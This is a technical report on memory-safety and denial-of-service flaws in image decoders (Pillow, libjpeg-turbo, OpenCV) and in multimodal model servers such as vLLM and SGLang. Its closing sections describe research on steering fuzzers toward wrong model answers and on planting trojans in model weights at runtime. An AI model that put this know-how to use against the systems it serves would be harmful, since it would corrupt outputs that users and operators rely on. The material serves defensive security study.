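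The first fix came out on 11 February 2026 and the second on 1 April, so even people who updated promptly were still exposed to the same faulty write for seven weeks. The official scores for the two flaws are 8.9 and 8.6. OSV's *GHSA-cfh3-3jmp-rvhc* (2026) classifies the first as a network attack and the entry for the second classifies it as local, although both attacks begin when a program opens a crafted PSD file.

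Libjpeg-turbo had almost the same problem. Its command-line tool, djpeg, read the width of a crop into an unsigned integer, which can't hold negative numbers, so a negative width became a very large positive one. The tool and the library both checked the width, but certain values made the checks overflow and miss the error. Both checks now use 64-bit integers, according to a copy of the change log on Searchfox, a site for searching source code. A similar patch to OpenCV, one of those that Xiao and colleagues reproduced, limits a picture's width and height and multiplies them as 64-bit numbers before checking the total.

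These mistakes have a long history. Pillow's *3.1.2* release notes describe one from 2016 in the JPEG 2000 encoder, which calculated its buffer size as width × height × components × bits per component, divided by 8. For a tile of 16,384 by 8,193 pixels with four components of eight bits each, the product is 4,295,491,584, which wraps to 524,288. Dividing by 8 gives a buffer of 65,536 bytes, but the pixels need 536,936,448. Red Hat's *CVE-2016-9190* describes another flaw from that year, in which negative dimensions in a crafted image made Pillow allocate too little memory.

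A number can also lose its upper bits when a program copies it into a smaller field. On Windows, Pillow read the dimensions of WMF and EMF drawings as 32-bit numbers but stored them in 16-bit header fields, which can't hold more than 65,535. A width of 65,546 would become 10. Pillow used the truncated dimensions to allocate the buffer but the full ones to copy from it, so it read past the buffer's end. A wide, short drawing has few enough pixels to pass Pillow's check for oversized images.

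### A decoder that returns more than the wrapper expects

CVE-2026-112403, an overflow in Pillow's JPEG code, involved no faulty arithmetic. It came from Pillow's draft mode for shrinking JPEGs, which an application can end up using without asking for it, because Pillow's `thumbnail` function turns it on automatically. With a crafted greyscale JPEG 8,000 pixels wide, the overflow happened like this:

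1. The application asks for a small thumbnail, and Pillow decides to load the picture at one-eighth of its size. It allocates a buffer for one row of 8,000 ÷ 8 = 1,000 samples. A sample is one colour value of one pixel, here one byte.
2. Pillow passes the scale to libjpeg-turbo and tells it to start decompressing.
3. The file is a lossless JPEG, a rare variant that libjpeg-turbo 3 can decode but can't scale. The decoder ignores the requested scale and prepares rows of 8,000 samples.
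4. Pillow gives the decoder the address of its buffer and asks for a row. The decoder writes 8,000 bytes into room for 1,000, so 7,000 bytes land outside.

Pillow could have caught this between steps 2 and 4. According to the libjpeg manual, in a copy kept by Google's graphics library Skia, the application reads the header, chooses its settings, starts decompression and then requests rows. The decoder had recorded the real width of its output before Pillow requested the first row, but Pillow never compared that width with its own.

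For years the missing comparison did no harm. According to *Python Pillow*, vuln.today's list of the library's flaws, libjpeg-turbo 2 and the original libjpeg rejected these lossless files, so only builds with libjpeg-turbo 3 are vulnerable. A newer decoder can break an assumption in an old wrapper even if both work correctly with ordinary files. Someone who moved from libjpeg-turbo 2 to 3 for its security fixes would have made this attack possible. Developers who upgrade a decoder therefore need to test their wrapper against the formats and variants the new version accepts, including ones their users never send.

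A decoder can make such mistakes less dangerous by refusing requests that it can't carry out. A patch in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-5ETTYD84 · libjpeg-turbo/libjpeg-turbo* (2026) shows that libjpeg-turbo's cropping function does this, stopping with an error if the JPEG is lossless. If the library had done the same for scaling, Pillow would have received an error instead of oversized rows.

The flaw is rated critical, with a score of 9.2, but The Hacker News reported that the advisory shows only a crash. Pillow 13.0.0 fixed both this flaw and an overflow in the handling of FlashPix images, which researchers showed could be used to execute commands.

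OSS-Fuzz had already crashed Pillow's JPEG function in 2022, while libjpeg was reading rows, according to Fluid Attacks' *OSV-2022-715 pillow* (2022). The record links the crash to a change in how Pillow decodes BLP textures, which can contain JPEG data. Pillow now decodes that data in its original colour mode.

CVE-2026-59205 is a similar overflow in Pillow's colour management, which uses the LittleCMS library. An application could set up a conversion that produced four bytes per pixel, then supply a greyscale image, with one byte per pixel, to hold the result. Pillow checked that the dimensions matched but not the colour modes. For a row of 1,000 pixels, LittleCMS would write 4,000 bytes into space for 1,000. As with the rank filter, an uploaded file can't cause the overflow alone, because the calling program has to make the mistake.

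### Storage left over from an earlier frame

Animated images and multi-page TIFFs contain several frames, and a program can save time by reusing one frame's memory for the next. In CVE-2026-96639, Pillow reused a buffer that was too small for the new frame.

For a greyscale first frame of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, Pillow allocates 1,000,000 bytes. A second frame with the same dimensions but in CMYK, the four-colour system used in printing, needs 4,000,000 bytes. Pillow updated its Python record of the image's mode but could keep the old native buffer, so the decoder would write up to 3,000,000 bytes past the buffer's end. The buffer would have been big enough if both frames had been greyscale or if the first had been the larger.

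Pillow's maintainers gave this flaw their highest severity rating. Whether an application is exposed depends on how it handles images with several frames. A classifier that loads only the first frame never decodes the second one into the old buffer, but a service that samples frames from an animation could do so on every request.

### Errors while saving a picture

Many services also encode pictures, for example to return a resized copy of an upload. The encoder may carry over comments, colour profiles and other metadata from the original file, so the sender can influence the encoder's output.

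Pillow's JPEG encoder had a 64-kilobyte output buffer. If a colour profile filled it, Pillow could write the picture's comment past its end. Anyone who could supply the picture could choose up to 64 kilobytes of the overflowing bytes, and the rest of the compressed image followed them. In the rank-filter flaw, the overflowing bytes were repeated values from the edge of the picture, so an attacker had much less control over them.

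An older overflow, CVE-2026-112393, had been in Pillow since 2013. It occurred when a program saved a compressed TIFF to memory, as a web service might do before sending a picture back, but not when it saved to an ordinary file. It also required metadata that the attacker could influence. The people who reported it crashed a process but needed a second flaw to run code.

Pillow had fixed a similar mistake in 2025, in its encoder for compressed DDS textures. That encoder also wrote to a buffer without checking how much room was left. With the default settings, any picture larger than 64 kilobytes after encoding could overflow the buffer.

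### Pointers to memory that is no longer valid

Some memory errors come from misusing pointers, which are variables that hold memory addresses, rather than from exceeding the size of a buffer. When a C program has finished with a block of memory, it frees the block so that the allocator can reuse it. Using the old address after that is a use after free, and freeing the same block twice is a double free. A pointer that the program never set is also dangerous, because it contains whatever value was in that location before.

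Pillow 13.0.0 fixed three flaws of these kinds, all in code that runs after something else has failed:

- **Text with an outline (CVE-2026-112893).** Pillow loads each character's shape from a font before drawing it. If the first shape failed to load, the clean-up code tried to free an address that Pillow had never set. If a later one failed, it could free an earlier shape again. An attacker had to supply the font, so a server that labels pictures with its own fonts was not exposed.
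- **Saving a TIFF to memory (CVE-2026-112396).** If libtiff rejected one of the settings, Pillow freed the output buffer but left libtiff's connection to it open. When Pillow closed the connection later, libtiff wrote its remaining data into the freed buffer.
- **Scaling a picture when memory is short (CVE-2026-112402).** Pillow allocated the output picture and then failed to allocate a small table. It freed the picture while handling the error and again during the normal clean-up. An attacker needed some influence over the picture's size, and the server had to run out of memory at the right moment.

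Code that handles failed allocations is hard to test well because it seldom runs in normal use. A developer may open thousands of valid images without one of these allocations failing. vuln.today lists a crash as the likely result of all three flaws and notes that nobody has demonstrated code execution with the TIFF flaw.

### Private data in returned pixels

In other cases, an image can leak data from the server. When a program allocates memory in C, the block usually still contains whatever was last stored there. If the program reads the block before filling it, the old contents may appear as pixels in the decoded image.

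Pillow had this problem with TIFF files, which divide a picture into horizontal strips or rectangular tiles. For a strip 1,000 pixels wide and 100 rows high, with three bytes per pixel, Pillow allocated 300,000 bytes and called libtiff to fill them. If the compressed data ran out after ten rows, libtiff filled only the first 30,000 bytes. Pillow still converted the whole strip, so 270,000 bytes of old memory became the lower part of the picture. The flaw, CVE-2026-112897, affected files with JPEG or Group 4 fax compression. Pillow read nothing outside the buffer, so a test that checks only for reads past the end would miss it.

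CVE-2026-112404 let Pillow read past the end of a buffer. A TIFF file uses tags to describe its image, and a crafted file can contain the same tag twice with different values. Pillow and libtiff could each use a different one. Suppose a greyscale tile measures 256 by 256 pixels, and libtiff uses a tag that specifies 8 bits per pixel while Pillow uses one that specifies 16. The buffer holds the 65,536 bytes that libtiff needs, but Pillow reads 131,072 bytes and includes the extra 65,536 in the picture.

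In 2020, a difference in how Pillow and libtiff handled a colour format had already led to a heap buffer overflow. Pillow 8.1.0 partly fixed the overflow, and 8.1.1 completed the fix. The duplicate-tag flaw affects versions from 8.1.0 onward. This timing suggests a connection to the incomplete fix but doesn't prove one.

The third example comes from McIdas, a format for weather satellite images. Pillow can open a McIdas file by memory-mapping it, which makes the file's contents appear as a range of memory. It took the stride, the distance from one row to the next, from the file's header. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3493* (2026), Pillow checked that the last stride ended inside the file, but not that the stride was at least as long as a row. For example, if a picture has 100 rows of 10,000 bytes each, starts at byte 256 and has a stride of 1, a file of 356 bytes passes the check, because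 256 + 100 × 1 = 356. But the last row starts at byte 355, and reading all of it takes the program to byte 10,355.

According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54058*, this flaw can disclose neighbouring memory or crash the service, depending on what lies beyond the mapped file. If the program reaches an unmapped address, the operating system normally stops the process. The flaw affects only files opened by name, so a server that passes uploads to Pillow from memory avoids it.

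Pictures can also pick up stray data during saving. In CVE-2026-59198, Pillow's encoder for the old TGA format allocated one bit per pixel for a black-and-white picture, then read one byte per pixel. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3494* (2026) works through the widest possible row:

- The format allows at most 65,535 pixels, for which Pillow allocated 8,192 bytes.
- The encoder read 65,535 bytes, so it could go 57,343 bytes past the end.
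- In a test on an ordinary copy of Pillow 12.2.0, a single output file contained 57,297 of those bytes.

The test didn't need a malformed input file, but it did need an application that saves black-and-white pictures as TGA with a particular compression setting, which Red Hat's *CVE-2026-59198* calls uncommon in Red Hat products. A separate flaw in Pillow's TIFF encoder was easier to reach. If an application opened a crafted TIFF of a few hundred bytes and saved it as TIFF again, Pillow could copy part of its own memory into the new file.

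An attacker benefits from leaked memory only if the system returns some of it. A photo editor that returns a PNG preserves each pixel exactly, so the attacker can recover the leaked bytes. A JPEG copy, or a thumbnail made by averaging pixels, loses detail but may still reveal part of another user's picture. A classifier that answers only "cat" or "dog" reveals almost nothing about the leaked bytes. Systems that return a written description or a list of numbers calculated from the picture reveal more than a classifier but less than a photo editor. The published tests don't measure how much private data an attacker could recover from such outputs. Leaked memory can also reach the attacker later, in images such as dataset browser previews.

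The attacker usually can't choose what leaks, but can send many files and look through the results. The leaked memory may hold parts of other requests, passwords or internal addresses. Addresses are especially useful because they help an attacker get around address space layout randomization (ASLR), which places code and data at unpredictable locations. One Pillow flaw, CVE-2026-112898, could return 512 bytes that included addresses and a stack canary, a secret value that programs use to detect certain overflows. It affected applications that let a user supply the palette for reducing a picture's colours, and an 80-byte PNG with an empty palette was enough to trigger it.

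A leak like this can make a separate write flaw much more dangerous. *WordPress libheif RCE* (Tiron, 2026) demonstrates an attack on WordPress that uses pixels returned by the server to get around ASLR, then uses a heap buffer overflow to run commands. The attack was built for exact combinations of software on Ubuntu and Debian, so it wouldn't work unchanged everywhere. Still, an operator who finds both kinds of flaw on one server should not judge them only by their separate scores.

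The table lists the main cases by type. The last column gives the worst demonstrated effect or, where no test result is known, the error described in the advisory. Several advisories also mention possible code execution that nobody has demonstrated. "Wrapper" includes Pillow's own code for reading, processing and saving images.

| Type of bug | Case | Location | Worst shown effect |
|---|---|---|---|
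| Unchecked length | OpenCV's BMP palette, 2017 | decoder | remote shell |
| Unchecked length | libheif's mask, CVE-2026-32741 | decoder | heap buffer overflow |
| Negative position, then integer overflow | Pillow's PSD reader, CVE-2026-25990 and CVE-2026-42311 | wrapper | write outside the buffer |
| Integer overflow | Pillow's rank filter, CVE-2026-59197 | wrapper | crash |
| Different output sizes | Pillow and lossless JPEG, CVE-2026-112403 | wrapper | crash |
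| Buffer kept between frames | Pillow's multi-frame images, CVE-2026-96639 | wrapper | write outside the buffer |
| Overflow while saving | Pillow's TIFF encoder, CVE-2026-112393 | wrapper | crash, or code execution with a second flaw |
| Invalid pointer | Pillow's outlined text, CVE-2026-112893 | wrapper | invalid free |
| Use after free | Pillow's TIFF encoder, CVE-2026-112396 | wrapper | crash |
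| Double free | Pillow's scaling code, CVE-2026-112402 | wrapper | crash |
| Unfilled buffer | Pillow's TIFF strips and tiles, CVE-2026-112897 | wrapper | old memory returned as pixels |
| Out-of-bounds read | Pillow's duplicate TIFF tags, CVE-2026-112404 | wrapper | neighbouring memory returned as pixels |
| Out-of-bounds read while saving | Pillow's TGA encoder, CVE-2026-59198 | wrapper | 57,297 bytes of memory in one file |

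## Crashes, endless loops and exhausted memory

An attacker can take an image service offline without corrupting its memory. A crafted file may crash the program, send it into an endless loop, take processing time that grows much faster than the file's size, or make the program allocate memory for an image far larger than the file. All four are denial-of-service attacks, which stop the service from responding but don't reveal or change data. Restarting the program helps only until the attacker sends the file again.

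### Crashes that Python can't catch

When Pillow can't read an image, it normally raises an exception, a Python error that the calling program can catch before moving on to the next request. But when native code makes an invalid memory access, the operating system usually ends the whole process, including every thread and request in it, before Python can raise an exception.

A program can also crash this way through a buffer overflow or by following a null pointer, which is a pointer set to point to nothing. Pillow's `Image.merge` function, which combines colour channels into one picture, checked the type of every channel except the first. If the first channel held 32-bit integers or fractions, the native code followed a null pointer. According to GitLab, an uploaded file in IPTC, a news industry format, could reach this code when a program opened the file and loaded its pixels. Pillow has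 no quick signature test for IPTC files, so the crafted file didn't need a recognisable header.

Pillow's rank filters also crashed the process if the picture had zero width or height. A program can produce such a picture by cropping to a box whose left and right edges are the same. A service that crops to a client's coordinates and then applies a median filter could therefore crash even when the image file is valid.

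### Loops that never end

Encapsulated PostScript (EPS) files can contain binary data, and a line before the data gives its length in bytes. Pillow uses that number to skip the data. If the number was negative, Pillow moved back to the same line and read it again, endlessly. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3452* (2026) lists versions 12.0.0 to 12.2.0 as affected. The code was new in 12.0.0, according to Pillow's *12.3.0* release notes, which also announce the fix.

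The loop ran inside `Image.open`, before the calling program could learn the image's dimensions, and it didn't require Ghostscript. Even a server that opened files only to check their dimensions was vulnerable.

A 5.6-kilobyte file in MIC, the Microsoft Image Composer format, caused another endless loop when a program checked the file's frame count. A service might do this before selecting frames for a model. The flaw affected only installations with the optional `olefile` package.

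Pillow had several similar problems in code that adds a picture to an existing PDF. The parts of a PDF refer to one another, and a crafted file can make those references form a circle. Pillow 12.2.0 started recording which trailers (the sections that list where a PDF's contents are) it had already read, so it could stop if one repeated. This check didn't catch a very long chain of different trailers, or circles elsewhere in the file.

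Faults outside the decoders can also cause endless loops. In 2017 Xiao and colleagues reported one, CVE-2017-12852, in NumPy, the standard Python package for numerical arrays. Its `pad` function, which adds values to the ends of an array, repeated a step for as long as the padding still to be added was greater than a variable called `safe_pad`. For an empty array that variable was negative, and the remaining padding never fell that low. The researchers used crafted sound files to hang a TensorFlow program that classifies city noises. A limit on the size of the input wouldn't have prevented this, because the array was empty.

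### Work that grows faster than the file

A GIF stores its comment in blocks of up to 255 bytes. Pillow added each block to the text it already had, which meant copying the whole comment so far. For n full blocks, the total is:

bytes copied = 255 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 255 × n × (n + 1) ÷ 2

A 2-megabyte comment has about 7,800 full blocks, and joining them this way copies 7.8 gigabytes. The copying grows with the square of the comment's length, so a 4-megabyte comment requires about 31 gigabytes of copying. Smaller blocks also increase the copying. If each block held a single byte, a 2-megabyte file would have about a million blocks and lead to about 500 gigabytes of copying. A program can avoid the problem by keeping the blocks in a list and joining them once at the end.

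The slowdown happened while Pillow was opening the file. A separate flaw made Pillow repeatedly copy parts of a long comment when saving a GIF, and that comment could come from the uploaded picture. When Pillow saved an animation as a multi-page PDF, the time grew with the square of the number of frames, so a 240-kilobyte animation could keep a processor core busy for minutes. Pillow had already fixed an accidental quadratic slowdown in its EPS reader in 2021. Such mistakes are easy to miss in testing because ordinary files have short comments and few frames.

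The slowdown was much steeper with XBM, an old format for black-and-white pictures. A 512-byte file kept one core busy for about six minutes before Pillow rejected it. Quadratic growth can't explain that, because 512 × 512 is only 262,144 steps, which take a fraction of a second.

The cause was a regular expression, a pattern that a program uses to search text. XBM files are written as C source code, and Pillow searches that text for the header. If several parts of a pattern can match the same characters, the search may try a huge number of ways to divide the text among them before failing. Security researchers call an attack on this weakness a regular expression denial of service, or ReDoS.

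An attacker would need very little bandwidth. On a 16-core server that decodes in 16 processes, 16 of these files, totaling 8 kilobytes, would occupy every core for six minutes.

A PDF keeps its pages in a tree, and a malformed file can list the same branch twice at every level. Pillow treated each listing as a separate branch, so the number of branches doubled at each level. Thirty levels would produce about a billion branches at the bottom, although the file describes only thirty. As with the circular references, an attacker could exploit this only if the application added pictures to a PDF the attacker had supplied.

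### Decompression bombs and Pillow's pixel limit

A decompression bomb is a small file that expands to a very large amount of data when a program decodes it. Images suit this attack because a few bytes in the header can specify enormous dimensions, and large areas of a single colour compress extremely well.

Pillow's main defence is a setting called `MAX_IMAGE_PIXELS`, which defaults to 89,478,485 pixels, or about 268 megabytes at three bytes per pixel. Above this limit, Pillow issues a warning but carries on. It refuses the picture with an error only above twice the setting, or 178,956,970 pixels, as GitLab's *CVE-2026-55379* (2026) explains. A picture just below that threshold takes up 716 megabytes at four bytes per pixel. Ten of them at once would need more than 7 gigabytes and trigger only warnings.

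In one flaw, an animated PNG of 126 bytes made Pillow allocate memory before it ran this check. The file declared a picture of 22,000 by 22,000 pixels:

22,000 × 22,000 × 4 bytes = 1,936,000,000 bytes

That is about 1.9 gigabytes, or 15 million times the size of the file. The picture had 2.7 times as many pixels as the error threshold allows, so the check would have refused it, but Pillow checked the dimensions only after allocating and filling a canvas of the declared size. A frame in an animated PNG can include an instruction to clear its area to a blank background before the next frame, and Pillow created the canvas while opening the file to prepare for this.

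Pillow also checked the size of EPS pictures too late. An application can ask Pillow to draw an EPS picture at a larger scale, which multiplies both the width and the height, so a scale of 4 produces 16 times as many pixels. Pillow checked the size only after Ghostscript had drawn the enlarged picture and written it to a file.

Files with several pictures could also get past the limit. MPO files hold several JPEGs, such as the left and right views from a 3D camera, and DCX files hold several pages. Pillow checked only the first picture when it opened the file, so a tiny first picture could hide an enormous second one. GIF files had a similar gap until 2022, when Pillow 9.2.0 added the check to later frames, according to Miggo's *CVE-2022-45198*. The gap in MPO and DCX files remained for another four years.

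After that fix, Pillow still mishandled oversized GIF frames. It rejected them with an error but kept the rejected dimensions in the image object. If an application caught the error and kept using that object, Pillow could allocate gigabytes for a file of about 60 bytes. An application that catches this error should therefore discard the image object.

Some of Pillow's code never called the size check. Pillow loaded fonts in PCF, an old bitmap format that stores a small picture of each character, without checking the size of those pictures. A single character's declared size can reach about 8.6 billion pixels, 48 times the check's error threshold. The missing check mattered only to services that accept fonts from users. Pillow's reader for GD images also skipped the check, but `Image.open` never selects that reader, so an application has to call it directly.

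### Memory that the pixel limit doesn't count

The pixel limit applies to the size of the finished picture, but a decoder can also use a lot of memory for other things. FITS, an astronomy format, allows gzip-compressed pixel data. Pillow 10.3.0 to 12.1.1 decompressed all of that data, however small the declared picture was. Pillow now reads only as much as the picture needs. Debian's *CVE-2026-40192* advises anyone who can't update to open only a chosen list of formats that excludes FITS.

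Pillow's PDF reader had the same flaw. It passed the expected length of the data to Python's `zlib.decompress`, apparently as a limit. Python uses that number only as the starting size of the output buffer and enlarges the buffer as needed, so a crafted PDF could expand to a gigabyte.

The JPEG 2000 flaw CVE-2026-59204 involved a buffer that grew from tile to tile. To work out how much memory a tile needs, Pillow adds up the widths of its colour components. It forgot to reset the sum before each new tile, so it treated the fourth of four equal tiles as if it were four times as wide. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3496* (2026) describes a test with a picture of 3,664 by 3,664 pixels, divided into four tiles, with four bytes per pixel:

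- One tile needs 1,832 × 1,832 × 4 = 13,424,896 bytes.
- By the fourth tile, the buffer had grown to four times that, or 53,699,584 bytes, the size of the whole picture.
- The process used at most 180,264 kilobytes with the flaw and 138,404 kilobytes without it.

The measured difference, 41,860 kilobytes, is close to the calculated extra buffer space. The flaw could make the buffer at most about as large as the whole decoded picture. For a picture just under Pillow's error threshold, that would be roughly another 700 megabytes. The flaw has a high CVSS score of 8.7, but it is much less powerful than the animated PNG because the attacker must send a picture that is already large.

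Pillow 12.2.0 fixed the FITS flaw, and 12.3.0 fixed the PDF expansion and the flaws in fonts, GD and JPEG 2000. The others were probably among the 39 that TrustList counted in Pillow 13.0.0.

By default, OpenCV's patched image reader accepts pictures up to 1,048,576 pixels in width and height, with no more than 1,073,741,824 pixels in total. OpenCV's developers added these limits because of a memory-safety flaw described by Xiao and colleagues. The BMP reader used the picture's height and stride to calculate where to start writing, and a crafted file could put that address outside the buffer. Rejecting extreme dimensions makes such calculations safer but does little to limit memory use. A colour picture with the maximum number of pixels takes up 3.2 gigabytes, and that maximum is six times Pillow's error threshold.

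### Why model servers are more vulnerable

A website that makes thumbnails can run many small processes and replace a crashed one in about a second, but a model server may have to reload a very large model. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, and reading it from a disk at 2 gigabytes per second takes 70 seconds. An attacker who could crash this server with one small file could keep the service down by sending the file about once a minute.

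A crash also affects other users, because model servers process many requests together to use the GPU efficiently. One process may hold dozens of unfinished answers when it crashes, and those users have to send their requests again, often to a server that has just restarted.

Some servers decode images in the same process that schedules requests, so the XBM file could delay every user's response without crashing anything. Adding threads wouldn't help, because standard Python lets only one thread run Python code at a time, and its regular expression search blocks the other threads until it finishes. Decoding in a separate process avoids this delay, but the two processes still compete for the machine's memory.

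Running out of memory doesn't always produce an error that a program can catch. A FlashPix flaw fixed in Pillow 6.2.2 led to an exception in 32-bit Python on Windows, but on 64-bit Linux the operating system killed the process. Linux often lets programs reserve more memory than the machine has, and kills a process when they try to use it all. It tends to kill one that uses a lot of memory, which may be the process that holds the model rather than the one that decoded the picture.

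A valid image can also crash a server, even if it is too small for a limit on large images to block. In vLLM, a single-pixel image crashed the whole server if it was running a model from the Idefics3 family. The pixel's data formed an array of shape 1 × 1 × 3, for height, width and colour channels. Corgea's *vLLM is vulnerable to DoS in Idefics3 vision models* explains that the image processor read the first number as the number of channels instead of the height. The wrong dimensions then caused an error that vLLM did not handle. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-22773 Detail* lists the affected versions as 0.6.4 up to but not including 0.12.0.

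### How video multiplies the memory

A server that accepts video needs a limit on the number of frames as well as on their size:

bytes needed = frames × width × height × channels × bytes per channel × copies

A vLLM flaw, CVE-2026-34755, left the number of frames unlimited when a client sent a video as a series of JPEG images, encoded as text and separated by commas. vLLM split the text at every comma and decoded all the pieces, although it takes only 32 frames by default from ordinary video files.

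Corgea's *vLLM* gives an example with frames of 640 by 480 pixels. Each frame takes up 921,600 bytes after decoding, so 5,000 frames take up 4.6 gigabytes. vLLM then combined them into a single array, which made a second copy and brought the total to about 9.2 gigabytes. With 32 frames, the two copies would have needed only 59 megabytes. Pillow's pixel limit couldn't prevent this because each frame has just 307,200 pixels.

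Corgea says a request with 5,000 frames is about 100 kilobytes. That can't be right, because it leaves only 20 bytes per frame, less than a JPEG's headers take up. At a more realistic 1,000 bytes per frame, the request would be nearly 7 megabytes after conversion to text. The attack would still work, but a limit on request size would be more likely to stop it.

This flaw has two CVE numbers, and their records disagree on the affected versions and the severity. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-144* (2026) lists vLLM as affected from version 0.7.0, while NVD's *CVE-2026-5497 Detail* starts at 0.8.0, so someone who read only the NVD record might think that 0.7.3 was safe. OSV scores the flaw 6.5, assuming that the attacker has an account, while Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-5497* (2026) scores it 7.5, assuming that anyone can send a request. Which score is more accurate depends on whether the operator requires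 a login.

SGLang, another open-source model server, had limits that did not work as intended. vuln.today's *Sglang* lists three such flaws from October 2026:

- **Limit applied too late (CVE-2026-109227).** For Qwen-VL models, SGLang decoded all of a video's frames at full size before shrinking them to the configured maximum. A one-minute 4K video at 30 frames per second has 1,800 frames, which take up 44.8 gigabytes at three bytes per pixel.
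- **Limit set by the client (CVE-2026-109228).** For GLM-V models, a request could include its own frame rate and maximum number of frames, and these replaced the server's values.
- **Limit switched off for everyone (CVE-2026-109229).** The image processor for one model, NanoNemotronVL, set Pillow's `MAX_IMAGE_PIXELS` to `None`, which disables the check. The setting applies to the whole process, so pictures for other models in that process lost their protection too.

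Audio can expand in the same way when it is decoded. vLLM limited the size of audio files that users uploaded for transcription but not the size of the decoded audio. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54233* (2026) reports that a 25-megabyte file expanded to 14.9 gigabytes, about 600 times its original size.

| Server and input | Affected versions | First fixed version | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, one-pixel image with Idefics3 | 0.6.4 to before 0.12.0 | 0.12.0 | NVD |
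| vLLM, video as a series of JPEGs | 0.7.0 to before 0.19.0 | 0.19.0 | OSV |
| vLLM, compressed audio | 0.19.0 tested | 0.23.1rc0, a test release | GitLab |
| SGLang, video with Qwen-VL | up to 0.5.21 | none listed | vuln.today |
| SGLang, video with GLM-V | up to 0.5.21 | none listed | vuln.today |
| SGLang, images after loading NanoNemotronVL's processor | up to 0.5.21 | none listed | vuln.today |

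A server written in a safer programming language can still run out of memory. The model server mistral.rs is written mainly in Rust, which prevents most memory-safety flaws but doesn't stop a program from allocating a buffer that is far too large. SecureLayer7's *mistral.rs* describes how the server downloaded pictures from web addresses without limiting their size, so an attacker's website could keep sending data until memory ran out. The server also set no limit on the number of frames it extracted from a video.

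## How a decoding flaw can change a model's answer

People notice quickly when a server crashes. If the model keeps running and gives a wrong answer, they may never find out.

A picture can cause a wrong answer without any software bug. *Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems* (He, Meng and colleagues, 2019) describes adversarial examples, which are normal inputs changed slightly, in ways that are hard for a person to see, to fool the model. These attacks exploit what the model has learned, so repairing the decoder doesn't stop them. A decoding flaw may instead give a correctly working model the wrong pixels, or damage the memory that holds the model or its results. Research on how such flaws affect deep learning began with two studies from 2017.

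### Two routes through memory

Xiao and colleagues looked for flaws in TensorFlow, Caffe, Torch and the packages they depend on, mainly by fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for failures. They found dozens of flaws. Fifteen received CVE numbers, and all 15 were in dependencies. Thirteen of these were in image libraries, with eleven in OpenCV and one each in libjasper (a JPEG 2000 decoder) and OpenEXR (a library for high dynamic range images). Of the other two, one was in NumPy and one was in `wave.py`, Python's module for WAV sound files.

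Their table gives a likely effect for each flaw: eight crashes, four cases of denial of service, two heap overflows and one integer overflow. It doesn't list a wrong answer for any of them, but the researchers describe two ways in which a memory error could produce one:

- The attacker overwrites the stored result, for example by changing the category that the model chose.
- The attacker takes control of which code runs next, so that the program skips the model or runs its steps in a different order.

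Xiao and colleagues argued that these two routes were possible but didn't demonstrate either. Their example of the first was OpenCV's BMP reader, which could write outside the picture's buffer and so "potentially overwrite classification results". They did demonstrate the remote shell, which they obtained from Caffe's sample classifier through the BMP palette overflow. Someone with that shell could probably have changed the program's answers too, but Xiao and colleagues don't report trying this.

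The first route also has a timing problem that they don't discuss. A program decodes the picture before it runs the model, so the model's result would normally overwrite anything the decoder had written in the same place. To change the answer, the stray write would have to alter something the model doesn't overwrite, such as its weights or the list that matches its output numbers to names.

### Steering a fuzzer towards wrong answers

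A fuzzer normally detects crashes and takes no notice of wrong answers. Stevens and colleagues got around this by making a wrong answer cause a crash, a method they call steered fuzzing. For OpenCV's face detector it worked like this:

1. They chose a photograph in which OpenCV found a face.
2. They made the program exit quietly if the image reader crashed, so the fuzzer would ignore ordinary crashes.
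3. They added a deliberate crash that occurred whenever OpenCV found no face.
4. They let the fuzzer, American Fuzzy Lop, alter the photograph until it triggered that crash.

After 10.1 million variations, the fuzzer produced a JPEG that clearly showed a face in Google Photos but that OpenCV rendered incorrectly. The method worked in all five trials. The error came from OpenCV, which gave the face detector a garbled picture, so the attack doesn't depend on what the model has learned and works on the first attempt.

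The researchers found seven bugs: three in OpenCV, two in Malheur (a program that groups malware by its behaviour), one in the machine learning package scikit-learn, and one in libarchive, which Malheur uses to open compressed files. They came closest to changing an answer through memory corruption in Malheur. A crafted archive made the program write past a buffer and into its table of features, where it could alter the entries for other people's files and so put those files in the wrong groups. However, the researchers switched off ASLR for this test, which made the attack easier, and Malheur reads archives rather than images.

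Three of the bugs received CVE numbers, all for crashes or code execution. Bugs that only changed the program's answers received none, and developers marked many of them as not to be fixed. Stevens and colleagues wrote that OpenCV's maintainers had acknowledged three vulnerabilities by January 2016, but Xiao and colleagues wrote that the developers had not confirmed any of them.

### Memory attacks on models since 2017

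Costales, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, changed a model's weights while the program was running. This planted a trojan, which makes a model give a chosen answer when the input contains a certain trigger and behave normally otherwise. They worked with four models, three that classified handwritten digits, small photographs and PDF files, and one that predicted steering angles for a car. A few small changes to the weights could be enough to plant the trojan. Changing weights is less likely to crash the program than injecting code, so the owner has less reason to suspect an attack.

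Costales and colleagues assume an attacker who can already run code on the machine, with administrator rights if necessary, and who has a copy of the model. They didn't use a decoder flaw, but one could let an attacker run code, and the attacker wouldn't need administrator rights if the decoder and the model shared a process.

*Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2023) reports that flipping a single bit in one compiled model reduced its accuracy from 87.20% to 11.00%, no better than guessing. Attackers can flip bits with Rowhammer, which disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing neighboring cells. According to The Hacker News (2026), University of Toronto researchers showed in July 2025 that this works on NVIDIA GPUs with GDDR6 memory and can reduce a model's accuracy by up to 80%. Rowhammer exploits the hardware and doesn't involve a decoder.

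Researchers have also used a remote request to trigger a buffer overflow in GPU code and alter a model's weights, but they had added the overflow to the software themselves for the experiment. Memory corruption can change predictions, but no published attack appears to have changed a running model's answers using only a crafted image and a real memory error in an image decoder.

### Pillow as a filter

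Stevens and colleagues tested a simple defence against images that crash OpenCV. Pillow opens each image first, and the program discards any that Pillow can't load. Of 3,197 images that crashed OpenCV, 7 got through:

7 ÷ 3,197 = 0.0022 = 0.22%

The paper gives the rate as 0.0022%, apparently because the researchers added a percent sign without multiplying by 100. The software behind the photo site Flickr let through 6 of the images.

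Even 0.22% leaves a risk, because an attacker needs only one image that works and can test candidates against Pillow beforehand. The fuzzer's images were also not made to get past Pillow, so the test can't show how well the filter would block images that were.

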